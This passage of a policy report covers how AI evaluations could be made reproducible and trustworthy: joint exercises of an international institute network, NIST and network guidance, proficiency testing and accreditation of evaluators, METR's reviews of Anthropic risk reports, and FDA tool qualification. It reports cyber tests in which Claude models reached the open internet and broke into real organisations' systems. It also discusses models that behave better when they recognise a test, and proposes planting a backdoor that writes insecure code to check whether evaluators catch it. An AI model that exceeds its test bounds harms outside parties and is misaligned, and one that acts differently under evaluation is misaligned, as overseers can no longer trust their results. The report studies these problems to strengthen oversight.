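Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member of the Network did in the three exercises. Their records and the exercise reports allow the following classification:

| Part | Who ran the models | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, GSM8K | US, UK, Singapore | Comparison, but not blind |
| Pilot, SQuAD2.0 | US, UK, Singapore | Comparison of different prompts |
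| Pilot, 14-language knowledge test | US | One laboratory |
| Second, safeguards | Singapore in all languages; Japan and Australia in one each | Mostly divided labour, with two parallel runs |
| Third, fraud and leaks | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Divided labour |
| Third, hacking | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Common baseline, then divided labour |

Dividing the work helped because no single institute had fluent speakers of all ten languages, and three institutes could test more settings by sharing them out. But it provides little evidence about whether laboratories can reproduce each other's results. In the hacking tests, for example, the best-fitting statistical model has terms for the benchmark, the AI model, the temperature, the tools and other settings, but none for the laboratory. If one institute's computers had lowered its scores, the analysis could have attributed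 the drop to whatever setting that institute was varying.

Dividing the work also leaves some members unable to check the results. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. The AI graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors but had little control over the graders. This evidence comes from published reports, which may omit some work, and it is unclear from them whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the work to lead. That would also improve the measurements, because an institute has to run the test before anyone can compare its results.

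Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026, so the Network has not yet published a comparison in which several members follow one protocol, submit blind results and report E_n scores.

### From joint tests to written practices

Findings from these exercises have begun to appear in guidance. After the pilot, the three institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

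Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two models with the same average score can fail in different ways. Users can plan around a model that always fails the same tasks, but not around one that fails different tasks each time. In the terms of ISO 5725, the researchers are asking evaluators to report repeatability for each task as well as for the total score.

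In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus, based on a meeting in San Diego two months earlier. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they include stating the purpose before testing, reporting methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and giving uncertainty estimates. Members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be or how much information to share. Information sharing matters for comparisons of dangerous abilities, because laboratories cannot test the same thing unless someone shares the questions.

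The Network's first full guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. (NAAIMES is the Network's new abbreviation.) Several of its recommendations address problems from the joint exercises:

- Evaluators should always score different models' responses in the same way. They may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the best it can do, but should keep them constant to test a particular prompt.
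- They should record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the code, and keep the full logs of both the model and any AI grader.
- They should check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample.
- They should adjust prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final score.

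The last recommendation would have made the SQuAD2.0 results easier to interpret, because the US team spent extra time improving its prompt for that benchmark. But it makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. On a 198-question benchmark with a score of 80%, keeping only 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test raises the standard uncertainty due to the choice of questions from 2.8 points to between 5.2 and 6.3. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

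The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, although the third exercise was about agents. After a meeting in Seoul in July, the Network said it would work on practices for agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is also written for one evaluator working alone, who could follow all of it without learning whether another laboratory would get the same score.

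### Whether agreement means the score is right

ISO 5725 separates precision, the agreement of results with one another, from trueness, the agreement of their average with an accepted reference value. A comparison without a reference value can test only precision, so it cannot detect a mistake that all the laboratories share.

When most laboratories agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the others are wrong unless their results are independent, and the pilot may contain a small example of this. After debugging, the US and Singapore scores on GSM8K differed by only 0.2 points, while the UK score was at least 1.4 points lower. The US and Singapore had used the same eight worked examples, which may partly explain their agreement.

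Shared software makes this problem worse. All three institutes in the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built. Common software removes accidental differences, but a broken task would lower every institute's score. A wrong answer key would likewise distort the results of every laboratory that used it. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they had confidently given a correct answer.

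NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to discover a badly configured model, but evaluators who look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer will tend to miss the mistakes that produce agreement. To avoid this, they could check a random sample of responses whatever the score, and report the result they had before making any corrections.

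A coordinator can also test for shared errors directly. At least one laboratory could write its own harness from the protocol instead of using the common one. The coordinator could also send every laboratory a set of stored responses for which experts have established the correct grades, including some responses that begin with a warning and then give harmful advice. Those grades would serve as a reference value, so the exercise would measure trueness as well as precision, at least for grading. This check works best where experts can settle the answer, as in mathematics, and less well for the borderline cases on which the Korean reviewers changed their minds.

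Neither check would detect a model that had memorised the benchmark. If GSM8K's problems were in Llama's training data, every institute would have measured the same inflated score, and better agreement between them would only have made that score look more reliable. To detect memorisation, the institutes would have had to give the model new problems of the same kind.

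## Testing and accrediting the evaluators

An evaluator can use a sound method badly. One of Anthropic's outside partners built cybersecurity tests in which the Claude models were told they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of these by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts that the search had missed and that staff found in August while gathering records to share with METR, the research organisation that measures task length.

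Staff can also correctly follow a faulty method. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Better-trained staff might have prevented the partner's mistake, but the institute needed a different procedure, and it has since changed its practice.

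### Two ways to check a laboratory

A proficiency test compares laboratories' results with an assigned value and applies a pass mark. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the coordinators who run these tests.

To accredit a laboratory, assessors examine its training, equipment, records and impartiality, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, and then list the specific tests they consider it competent to perform. Accreditation to measure lead in blood does not cover measuring cocaine in urine. Under the standard, laboratories are also expected to compare their results with those of other laboratories where a suitable exercise exists, so accreditation often includes proficiency testing.

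### Clinical laboratories

In 1947 the American doctors William Belk and F. William Sunderman published a survey of hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania. They had sent the laboratories samples for common chemical measurements, and unsatisfactory results outnumbered satisfactory ones.

Checks became compulsory only in 1967, when a US law introduced them for laboratories that tested samples from other states. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, studied the results from July 1969 to October 1971, partly to learn whether laboratories improved as they kept taking part. In January 1971, 24 years after Belk and Sunderman's paper, the health department also commissioned the bureau to survey laboratories nationally. The bureau considered it impractical to combine earlier surveys because they had covered different substances, periods and numbers of samples.

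After press reports about misread cervical smears, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). They cover nearly every US laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes, though those performing only the simplest tests are exempt from proficiency testing. For most tests subject to proficiency testing, an approved organisation sends each laboratory five samples three times a year. If the target for a glucose sample is 100 milligrams per decilitre, a result from 92 to 108 counts as correct. A laboratory normally needs four correct results out of five to pass a round, but for blood groups it needs all five. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lose permission to perform the test.

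Laboratories know which samples come from the examiner, so they can give them to their best technician or repeat the measurement until they trust the result. In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control reported on an experiment in which they avoided this problem by sending urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories through the laboratories' own clients, so that the samples looked routine. Some laboratories missed most of the samples containing certain drugs, and the team concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

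The CLIA rules require a laboratory's usual staff to run the test samples alongside patients' samples, and no more often than they run those. The rules also forbid laboratories to discuss results with each other before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere. At first, a laboratory that intentionally sent a test sample to another laboratory lost its certificate for at least a year. Congress gave the regulator more discretion in 2012 because staff sometimes forwarded test samples out of routine, as they would a patient's.

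### A scheme for AI evaluators

A similar scheme for AI evaluators could use models with a planted fault. For example, it could test whether evaluators can find a hidden tendency to write insecure code, and measure how often it appears:

1. **Plant the fault.** The coordinator takes ten copies of an open model and trains five of them to insert a security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain company. It gives the other five a similar amount of harmless training, so that evaluators cannot pick out the faulty copies by checking which weights have changed.
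2. **Assign a value.** Training does not always work as planned. The coordinator therefore runs thousands of requests that mention the company, and experts check the code. Suppose that one copy inserts a flaw 30% of the time.
3. **Distribute the models blind.** Ordinary clients of the evaluators submit the copies as paid jobs, under neutral names and without saying how many are faulty.
4. **Collect the results.** Evaluators submit their findings, uncertainties and logs by a deadline, without consulting one another.
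5. **Mark the results.** An evaluator passes the first part by classifying at least nine of the ten copies correctly. The second part compares its estimate of the flaw rate with the assigned value.
6. **Apply the consequences.** After one failure, the evaluator has to find the cause and review its recent reports. After a second, it may no longer offer this test until it passes again. Sharing answers carries a separate and heavier penalty.

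Ten copies are better than the five samples that clinical laboratories receive, because here each answer is only yes or no. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five copies would get at least four right 19% of the time. With ten copies and a pass mark of nine, the chance of passing this way is 1%.

For the second part, the coordinator can use a z score, which is common in proficiency testing:

z = (x − X) / σ

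Here x is the evaluator's result, X is the assigned value and σ is a standard deviation that the coordinator chooses according to how accurate the result needs to be. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory. If X is 30% and σ is three percentage points, an evaluator that reports 27% has a z of −1, and one that reports 18% has a z of −4. Unlike the E_n score, z does not depend on the evaluator's stated uncertainty.

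Evaluators would also need enough data. With 100 responses, even a perfect method would fall outside the satisfactory range about one time in five by chance. With 500, this would happen less than once in 200 attempts.

The scheme would catch graders that overlook flaws, harnesses that cut off the end of a program, and evaluators that raise false alarms. It could also test whether an evaluator's test environment is isolated from the internet. The coordinator could train the copies to try to contact a harmless web address it controls, and any visit would show that the environment could reach the internet. A check like this might have caught the mistake in the tests run by Anthropic's partner before a model reached anyone else's systems.

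### When nobody knows the true answer

An evaluator that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise naturally in training. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous hidden tendency and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If it finds 90% of both planted and natural tendencies, a model it clears still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it finds 90% of planted tendencies but only 30% of natural ones, the chance is about 7%, even though its result on the proficiency test would be the same.

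Clinical coordinators sometimes lack a reference value too, and then use the average result from laboratories with similar methods. Averaging evaluators' results would not help detect deception in AI models if the evaluators all miss the same signs of it.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, much as a laboratory might take special care with an examiner's samples. Here, however, it is the model that changes its behaviour, and even an honest evaluator may not notice. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

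Blind distribution, in which evaluators don't know that an assignment is a test, would also be difficult with the most advanced models. Only a few companies make them, and an evaluator expecting a new Claude model would quickly notice if it received a small open one. A developer could include an altered version of its own model in a real assignment, but it would then be helping to test its own evaluators, so a neutral coordinator would have to choose the fault and keep the answer confidential.

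### The access promised in September 2026

Outside evaluators have recently gained much more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. At the end of the month, President Trump announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the heads of large technology companies, who agreed to work with external auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the commitment's text mentions no penalties. Companies also appear free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private.

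Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and rules out those with shares in the company they evaluate.

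Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's powers at will. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants. Proficiency testing would not resolve doubts about independence, since an evaluator with close friends at the developer could still pass every round. Accreditation could help, because assessors also look at impartiality.

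Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but the evidence still depends on how the evaluator uses that access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, makes this distinction in its title and asks how to make the results of the new access useful. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, believes evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

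### What METR could confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can establish with different levels of access. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not automate research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

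The August report made a harder claim, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

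The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report would therefore have reassured readers too much, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the full version.

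Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish that the models had no hidden dangerous aims, and they were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Trials on models with planted aims would at least show which kinds of misalignment the methods can detect.

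METR had much more access for its next assessment, which ran from August to late October and covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, this access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic had said publicly that the acceleration was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The acceleration is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much, so "about two" would have been a fairer description.

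METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have read it differently.

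### Whether to accredit evaluators now

Accreditation already exists for some narrow AI tests. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme covers biometrics, and the American laboratory iBeta is accredited to test whether a photograph or mask can fool a face recognition system. Such a test has a known answer, because the tester knows which faces are fake. Nothing similar is in wide use for judging whether a general-purpose model is deceptive.

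*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors. Companies would opt in and pay fees, which the clearinghouse would use to support auditors. It would also assign auditors to companies, so that companies could no longer choose a lenient one. The federation overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select, since government institutes also test models. A more serious weakness is that participation is voluntary, so the developer most in need of an audit can stay out. The federation also fears that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent and less expert, and a federal clearinghouse might be weakened in the same way.

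The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a looser arrangement in which companies, governments and donors all fund non-profit auditors, so that none depends on a single funder. It also notes that any accredited auditor would find it hard to verify that the model a company submits is the one it later releases.

Accrediting evaluators early could lock in poor methods. Laboratories that had paid to qualify would have a reason to resist changes, and customers might take a certificate as proof that the underlying test works. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues support this worry in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (2026), concluding that many existing practices are poorly suited to AI agents. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing"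 because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies' claims are too vague to check. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies already use outside reviews to support their safety claims, and redactions can prevent the scrutiny that Cotra wants. Proficiency testing could provide some of that scrutiny. The planted models would contain no company's secrets, so the coordinator could publish every result and log after each round, even when an evaluator's real assessments are heavily redacted.

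It therefore makes sense to begin proficiency testing before general accreditation. Early rounds could be voluntary and carry no penalties while coordinators learn whether their planted faults are realistic. Accreditation could start with routine tasks that can be clearly judged right or wrong, such as running a specified benchmark, keeping complete logs and isolating a model from the internet. An accreditation body can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within agreed limits without a new assessment each time. Judgements about whether a model has hidden aims should stay outside that scope until evaluators show that they can find such aims when someone else has planted them.

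## Qualifying an evaluation method for regulatory use

A competent laboratory still needs a test that the regulator will accept. If every company uses its own test, the regulator has to judge the test as well as the product each time. The FDA avoids this by qualifying a tool once for a stated context of use. The procedure is a useful model for AI evaluations, but it is slow and few tools have completed it.

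### Three submissions

Congress wrote the route for drug tools into law in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. It covers biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a biological process, such as the level of an enzyme in the blood. It also covers clinical outcome assessments, which record how patients feel or function, and some animal models. FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) describes three submissions:

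| Submission | What the applicant provides | Target for review |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | The tool, the need for it, a proposed context of use and the scientific reasoning | 3 months |
| Qualification plan | Existing data, gaps in them, and the studies and analyses that will fill the gaps | 6 months |
| Full qualification package | All studies with their protocols, results and analysis code, and usually data on each subject | 10 months |

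The FDA has to accept each submission before the applicant can make the next. Staff first check that the submission is complete. This check has no time limit, and the target period for review starts only when they declare the submission reviewable. Specialists then assess it, and a committee of FDA scientists and senior medical officers decides whether to accept it. At the last stage, the committee can qualify the tool for a different context from the one proposed. The guidance doesn't specify how good the evidence has to be, so applicants learn much of this from the FDA's replies.

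The context of use for a qualified method can be as short as one paragraph. In November 2025 the FDA qualified glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps doctors tell liver damage from muscle damage in drug trials. The usual liver tests can be misleading here because injured muscle also raises their readings. The one-paragraph context of use in the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) limits the enzyme to trial participants with muscle injury or degeneration, requires the standard liver tests alongside it, and warns that nobody has studied it in people who already have liver disease.

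A different FDA centre runs the programme for medical device tools. The programme accepts outcome assessments, biomarker tests and non-clinical models, which include computer simulations and physical stand-ins for parts of the body. An AI benchmark most resembles these non-clinical models, since its tasks stand in for situations outside the laboratory. The device programme has two phases, a proposal and a qualification, and the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each tool it qualifies. For drug tools, it also publishes its decisions on letters and plans, and it keeps records of withdrawn projects public.

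### An AI tool for reading liver biopsies

In December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI drug development tool, PathAI's AIM-NASH (FDA, 2025). The software scores fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring in images of liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. A pathologist then accepts or rejects each score. Trials use these scores to choose patients and to judge whether a drug worked, but pathologists often disagree about them.

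PathAI sent its letter of intent in April 2020, five years and seven months before the FDA announced the qualification. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, the company had a decision on the letter by September and submitted a draft plan in December. The FDA then issued three memoranda on whether the plan was reviewable, the last in March 2022. Eleven months later, the agency asked for more information, and PathAI sent another revision in March 2023.

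The European Medicines Agency reviewed the tool separately and finished first, in February 2025. Its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the evidence. To train the software, 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations marking features in the images. PathAI tested the software on biopsies from one trial that it had not used in training, and then on biopsies from two more. The company locked the software only after it had passed both tests, so that it could not change during the main validation studies.

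PathAI set the pass marks in advance using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. To pass, the tool had to agree with a consensus of three experts nearly as well as pairs of pathologists agreed with each other on average. The low end of its confidence interval could be at most 0.1 below that average. For scarring, the pathologists averaged 0.65, so the low end had to be at least 0.55. The tool scored 0.70, with a low end of 0.65. The comparison was lenient because a consensus varies less than a single opinion, so an individual pathologist would also tend to agree better with the consensus than with a colleague.

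The clinical validation was fairer because it compared pathologists with and without the tool against the same kind of expert consensus. It covered more than 1,400 biopsies from four trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review of AI in medicine. Pathologists with the tool did better on inflammation and swollen cells and were no worse, within margins set beforehand, on fat and scarring.

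The European regulator then asked for separate results for each stage of scarring. Of the 170 biopsies that the experts had placed at stage 1, pathologists using the tool agreed on only 34.7%, against 60.0% for pathologists working alone. Those using the tool placed 77 of the 170 at stage 2 or 3, the stages from which many trials recruit. PathAI replied that the numbers for single stages were small, that the expert consensus was itself imperfect, and that the total number of biopsies placed at stages 2 and 3 was almost the same with the tool (944) as in the expert consensus (943). But PathAI's table shows that only 804 biopsies were in both groups, so a trial that relied on the tool would have recruited some different patients.

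The context of use narrowed over time. PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* describes the tool in its title as a "surrogate endpoint". The context agreed in Europe limits the tool to assisting a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, with images from one named scanner model.

The European opinion is also valid only for the locked version, which gives the maker of an AI tool a reason not to improve it. Major changes may require a new qualification. The European Medicines Agency has no procedure for smaller changes, so every drug company that uses an updated version has to document them in its own application.

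### The record so far

Friends of Cancer Research, a US organisation that works on drug policy, studied the FDA's public database of biomarker projects. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) found 99 projects listed by July 2025. The FDA had accepted 61 of them and qualified eight, none under the procedure that Congress created in 2016. Thirty had not moved beyond the letter of intent.

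The numbers have improved a little since then. The FDA qualified three biomarkers in the last two months of 2025. It counted 20 qualified tools across all its drug tool programmes on 1 January 2026, including 11 biomarkers and eight outcome assessments (FDA, 2026). By 31 July there were 22, with 160 projects in development (Singh Deo, 2026, *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*). Many AI evaluations would be new kinds of tool, like those in ISTAND, a separate programme that had 27 projects and had not yet qualified any.

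Outcome assessments have a similar record. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) counted 86 projects and seven qualifications by October 2024. Qualification took six years on average. All but one of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech; the other is at Howard University.

The two studies give very different review times:

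| Submission | FDA target (months) | Biomarkers, median (Collins and colleagues) | Outcome assessments, average (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 3 | 6, or 13.4 since the 2020 guidance | 3.6 |
| Qualification plan | 6 | 14, or 11.9 since the 2020 guidance | 8.4 |
| Full package | 10 | Not calculated | 12.5 |

Part of the difference comes from when each study starts counting. Collins and colleagues count from the day the applicant submits, while Yang and colleagues, like the FDA, count from the day the agency declares the submission reviewable. That first check took an average of 27 days for letters and 76 days for plans on outcome assessments, which is too short to explain the whole gap. Biomarkers may also be harder to review. Measured from the FDA's start date, just under half of the reviews of outcome assessments were late. The news service AgencyIQ notes in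 *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* that no law requires the agency to meet its targets.

Applicants were slow too. Biomarker projects took a median of 32 months between the decision on the letter and the submission of a plan. But when an applicant had submitted more than one plan, Collins and colleagues used the date of the last one, so the figure can include time that the FDA spent on earlier versions. PathAI, for example, sent its first draft three months after the decision on its letter and its March 2023 revision after 30 months, so it would be misleading to count all 30 months as writing time.

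Qualification also did little to change which tools companies used. Yang and colleagues found that only three of the seven qualified assessments had supported the FDA's review of a drug, and none as the main measure of success. The most successful was the KCCQ, a questionnaire for heart failure patients. The FDA had considered its results in a drug review as early as 2003, 17 years before qualifying it.

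### Why so few tools qualify

Lack of funding is one explanation for the slow pace of biomarker qualification. Drug companies pay fees that support the review of new drugs, but the biomarker programme has no such income. Collins and colleagues want some of these fees to go to the FDA divisions that help review qualification plans. More staff would probably shorten the reviews, but would be less help to applicants who are still collecting data.

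Another explanation is that the evidence is hard to produce. Plans for surrogate endpoints took a median of 47 months. The FDA did not qualify its first surrogate endpoint, bone density as a predictor of fractures, until late 2025, almost a year later than expected according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. Europe's experience also suggests that the FDA's budget is only part of the problem. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counted 77 biomarker procedures there from 2008 to 2020, of which nine (12%) led to a qualification opinion. The FDA's rate is similar, at eight out of 61 (13%). The comparison is rough, because some European applicants were only seeking advice on their studies.

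Incentives are weak as well. The applicant pays for evidence that its competitors can then use for free. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) adds that a company can often get a biomarker accepted more quickly for its own drug. This fits the list of applicants for outcome assessments, where public-private partnerships submitted 43% of the projects, academics 42% and the private sector only 15%. (A 2025 Harvard study by Shahzad and Stern examines who takes part in the biomarker programme.)

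Finally, companies are unsure what they gain. PathAI (2025) says that drug developers who use its qualified tool need not resubmit the evidence or go through another review of it. The Friends of Cancer Research working group, which included a PathAI employee, reports that companies doubt whether the FDA's drug reviewers will rely on a qualified tool without asking for more evidence. EXACT, a questionnaire about lung disease, shows how both can be true. Five years after qualifying it, the FDA told a company that the questionnaire was more suitable as an exploratory measure than as a secondary endpoint. This was consistent with the qualification, which covered only exploratory use, but it was a small benefit for the work involved.

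These critics are not independent of one another, because two of the Genentech researchers also sat on the working group. Most of the group's members came from companies that would benefit from faster acceptance. The critics' dates and counts, which come from public FDA records, are more reliable than their explanations. By October 2024, the FDA had refused only one outcome assessment at the final stage, so most projects had stalled long before anyone judged their full evidence. This makes it less likely that so few tools have qualified because the FDA is properly strict.

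### Acceptance without qualification

Qualification is voluntary, so a company can use an unqualified tool in a drug application if the FDA's reviewers agree that it suits that drug. The St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, an older alternative to EXACT, was included on the labels of three drugs this way, but EXACT was not included on any of the three.

A method can gain wider acceptance through repeated use. In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers wanted to use the small number of cancer cells that remain after treatment as an early sign of whether a drug works. The FDA consulted an advisory committee of outside experts on this use instead of waiting for formal qualification. The agency also holds informal meetings on new methods and writes letters of support to encourage further work, without committing to accept the tool.

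Individual drug reviews are faster for the company and protect its data, but other companies may have to repeat the work. Evidence from drugs that fail is especially likely to be lost, even when it is useful for evaluating the tool. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) therefore explores ways to reuse biomarker evidence from one drug review in the next, separately from any reform of qualification.

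### A route for AI evaluations

The hypothetical cyber evaluation shows how a similar route could work for AI. The threshold for deciding whether a developer has to run an uplift study with novices is a score of 20% on 50 intrusion tasks.

Anyone could apply to have an evaluation method qualified, including a research institute, a consortium or an AI developer. A developer whose own models will be tested should not supply all the evidence, so laboratories that build no models would have to reproduce the main results. The letter of intent would name the decision the test is meant to inform and the developers subject to that decision. If there is only one such developer, the regulator should judge the test as part of that developer's case rather than qualify it separately.

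**Plan.** The applicant would set the acceptance criteria before collecting new data. Suppose it promises that two laboratories will score within three points of each other 95% of the time. At a score of 20%, the variance of a single attempt is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Assume that half of this, 0.08, comes from differences between attempts at the same task. With five attempts at each of the 50 tasks, the standard deviation between runs is

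√(0.08/250) = 0.018

or 1.8 points. Two laboratories that made no mistakes would then differ by more than three points about a quarter of the time. They would need at least 14 attempts per task to meet the criterion, and 20 would leave some room for real differences between laboratories. The reviewer could send the plan back and have the context of use changed from five attempts to 20, before anyone had paid for the validation.

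**Evidence package.** Showing that scores are reliable is easier than testing the 20% threshold, which takes uplift studies on many models. Suppose the applicant studies ten low-scoring models and none gives novices substantial help. The true share of low-scoring models that do could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate a sample of ten would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 models, the limit falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that every study gives the right answer and that the models are a fair sample of future ones. Few applicants could afford 30 controlled studies, so they should choose models that score just below 20%. As the results for stage 1 scarring show, a tool can do well overall and still make many mistakes near the threshold.

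The regulator could qualify the test in two steps, as Friends of Cancer Research proposes for biomarkers. At the first level, it would accept the score as a sound measure of what a model can do alone on these tasks. At the second, after enough uplift studies, it would accept a low score as a reason to skip the novice study. The limited use of EXACT suggests that developers may see little value in the first level. First-level qualification would still settle disputes about the measurement, and the scores collected in the meantime could help the applicant choose models for the uplift studies.

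A committee of government staff and outside experts, none of whom hold shares in AI companies, would decide whether to qualify the method. It should include some of the officials who will later read developers' safety reports, because they are less likely to demand the same evidence again if they have helped to set the context of use.

Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, a company can measure it with any instrument or method that it shows gives equivalent results. An AI regulator could likewise accept any evaluation harness that reproduces the certified scores of several frozen models. If it required one particular harness, the owner of that harness would control who could run the test and at what price.

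**Publication.** The FDA withholds trade secrets but publishes its decisions and the central information in each submission. For an AI test, the questions themselves have to stay secret while the test is in use:

| Publish at once | Keep secret until retirement |
|---|---|
| Context of use, including excluded uses | Live tasks and their solutions |
| Acceptance criteria, results for each model and uncertainties | Logs that would reveal the tasks |
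| Harness code and a few example tasks | Grading notes for individual tasks |
| Refusals, withdrawals and the reasons for them | |

The regulator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Once the tasks are retired and published, outsiders could use the fingerprint to confirm that the committee had reviewed the same tasks. Some retired tasks might have to stay secret because they would help real attackers. At least two teams that did not help write the tasks should also check every task in confidence and publish the number of errors they find.

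An FDA qualification lasts until the agency modifies or withdraws it. An AI test's qualification needs an end date, perhaps after a year, because new models may differ from those used to validate the test. It should also end early if the tasks leak, or if an uplift study finds that a model scoring below the 20% threshold gives novices substantial help. The test can be retired once nearly every new model scores above the threshold, because nearly all of them will then need an uplift study anyway.

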